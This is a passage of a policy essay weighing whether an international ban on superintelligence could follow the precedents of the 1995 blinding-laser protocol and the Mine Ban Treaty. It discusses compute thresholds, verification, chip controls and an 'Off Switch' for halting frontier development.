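*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar contrast between the lack of international agreement on AI risks and the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm. Partly for that reason, they want companies to report incidents, since a public record could build support for stronger measures. This is sensible, but it means waiting for a bad enough incident, and supporters of a superintelligence ban believe that the first serious one might leave no chance to respond.

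A convincing demonstration might partly serve the same purpose. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators design tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues have since run a related trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), they reported that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Better models might produce a different result, but campaigners who rely on demonstrations also have to accept results that don't support their case.

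### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a better precedent than the mine ban for a danger that has not yet arrived, because governments prohibited the weapon before any army had deployed it on a battlefield. They had last done that in 1868, when they banned exploding bullets, according to an ICRC press release in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

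Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that a Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states opposed this, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on how the lasers worked, what they did to eyes and whether existing law already forbade them. Because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead, the experts at one meeting compared different battlefield injuries.

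The ICRC had very few victims of blinding lasers to point to. It told reporters about an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him (Ratnasabapathy, 1995, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*). The cover of its 1994 campaign brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. That spring, a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised in a sales leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments ended much of the indifference in government ministries.

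Human Rights Watch published a report on the American lasers in May, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the CCW review conference opened in Vienna, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, described a "stunning reversal" of American policy but pointed to loopholes in the protocol.

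Campaigners won without mass casualties, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ban a technology in advance. A company's plans helped their case as much as any injury did. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher could similarly help persuade officials who still think of superintelligence as science fiction.

But the laser ban does not support the Ottawa method. Governments agreed on it in a consensus forum, after the main opponent had changed its position. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the same conference was supposed to deal with both mines and lasers but completed only its work on lasers. The obvious difference is that the United States and other military powers were prepared to give up blinding lasers. The laser ban also took nine years from first proposal to adopted text, and nine years from December 2026 would be the end of 2035.

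In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued that the CCW could ban autonomous weapons as it had banned blinding lasers. The ICRC had expected blinding lasers to cost no more than ordinary rifles, so any army that used them would soon have faced them too. This helped convince militaries that they were better off if nobody had them. The protocol also still allowed useful lasers, such as those for measuring distance and guiding weapons, which answered the complaint that a ban would hold back technology.

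Crootof (2015), a law professor, disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Crootof listed 12 traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and thought that only one of them, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers had many of the others. Armies understood exactly what they were giving up and had alternatives, such as lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and the protocol still allows lasers that kill.

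Superintelligence would be hard to ban, judging by Crootof's list. It would be new, extremely disruptive and, if it worked as its developers hope, far more effective than any substitute. Nobody can say exactly which systems would count as superintelligence. The strongest point in favour of a ban is that no armed force depends on it yet, but that advantage will shrink as armed forces use more AI.

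The argument that rivals will soon make cheap copies is also weaker for AI. Experts at the ICRC's meetings thought rich countries would keep their lead in lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. Some people who want to win the race to superintelligence expect the winner's lead to be permanent, so warning them that rivals will catch up may encourage them to hurry. A ban would depend on leaders believing that superintelligence would endanger its owner too. That argument appeals more to self-interest than to sympathy for victims, and the most important governments to persuade are those in Washington and Beijing.

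A humanitarian framing can therefore support testing and incident reports now. It has little to do with chip controls, which are easier to defend on security grounds.

### A simple ban with light verification

The mine ban was simple because its drafters could define a mine by what sets it off, though governments meeting in Vienna in February 1997 were still divided over one word of the definition. A superintelligence ban would have to stop developers before they built the prohibited system, so officials would have no finished product to examine. Most proposals instead rely on the amount of computation used in training, which officials can at least measure. The proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range.

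Any number would also go out of date as training methods improved. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise it as often as "every couple of months". The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* warns that if rules for autonomous weapons depend on a single metric, states will argue about gradations while armies deploy the weapons. It favors rules about what a system may do. This is good advice for AI on the market but less helpful for a ban on development, because a system must already exist before it can break such rules.

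An article in Just Security makes a related criticism of the laser protocol, which assumed that blindness was incurable. It argues that medical progress might undermine that assumption, so the law should rely on principles instead of naming technologies. In an AI treaty, a principle would last longer than a numerical limit, but companies could dispute it much more easily.

The Mine Ban Treaty is a partial precedent for a ban on development. Maslen and Herby write that it was the first treaty of humanitarian law to prohibit developing a weapon as well as using it, and that governments would have to watch research with both military and civilian uses. The treaty also makes each member responsible for preventing and punishing violations by anyone on its territory. Most frontier AI developers are private companies, so an AI treaty could copy that rule almost word for word, though it would work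 only where the government wanted to enforce it.

Light verification was acceptable for mines because a hidden minefield endangers only the people who live near it. That reason does not apply to superintelligence, because a single system that nobody could control would endanger every country, including those that complied with the treaty.

A level of cheating that barely matters for a mine ban could defeat a superintelligence ban. Suppose there are ten possible violators, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If they are states that have promised to clear equally dangerous minefields, the treaty removes 95 per cent of the danger on average. If they are AI developers and one success is enough to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one cheats is about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, and not every developer that cheated would succeed.

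An AI treaty would also leave less time to catch cheating. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have 180 days to submit their first report. Under the same rule, a new member could build a data centre before it had to declare anything. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so even a short secret programme could change which country was ahead.

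According to Finke, if members could not shut down each other's data centres, the great powers would keep to an agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. The record on mines is discouraging, because Russia has accepted isolation and five European governments left the Mine Ban Treaty when they feared for their security. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, rather than the six months the Mine Ban Treaty requires, so that they could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. A shorter notice period might make governments more willing to join, but it would also make the agreement easier to abandon in a crisis.

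None of this is a serious problem for rules that apply on members' own territory. If one member fails to test the models on its market, its own people bear most of the risk. Amir argues that a pause in AI development fails because each side must trust the other. Amir instead recommends rules that help a country whether or not its rivals follow them, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines between major powers. Testing AI before hospitals and banks rely on it also helps a country regardless of what its rivals do, and annual reports like those on mines would probably be enough to verify it. Middle powers could also draft such rules even though they can't force anyone to adopt them.

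Controls on chips need more than annual reports, because smugglers could move chips through a single careless member state. But officials can look for physical evidence. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that chip makers report their sales, that cloud companies identify their customers, and that inspectors use customs records, satellite images and data on electricity use to find large data centres. Tracking devices inside chips would help, but they need further research and might require replacing or modifying chips already in use.

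*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes building an "Off Switch" before anyone agrees on a ban. This would be the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier development if governments decide to. Governments that disagree about superintelligence could still want it, since its monitoring would also help them against terrorists. It works best while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Middle powers could begin with the data centres on their own territory, but the Off Switch would not be much use until the United States and China included theirs.
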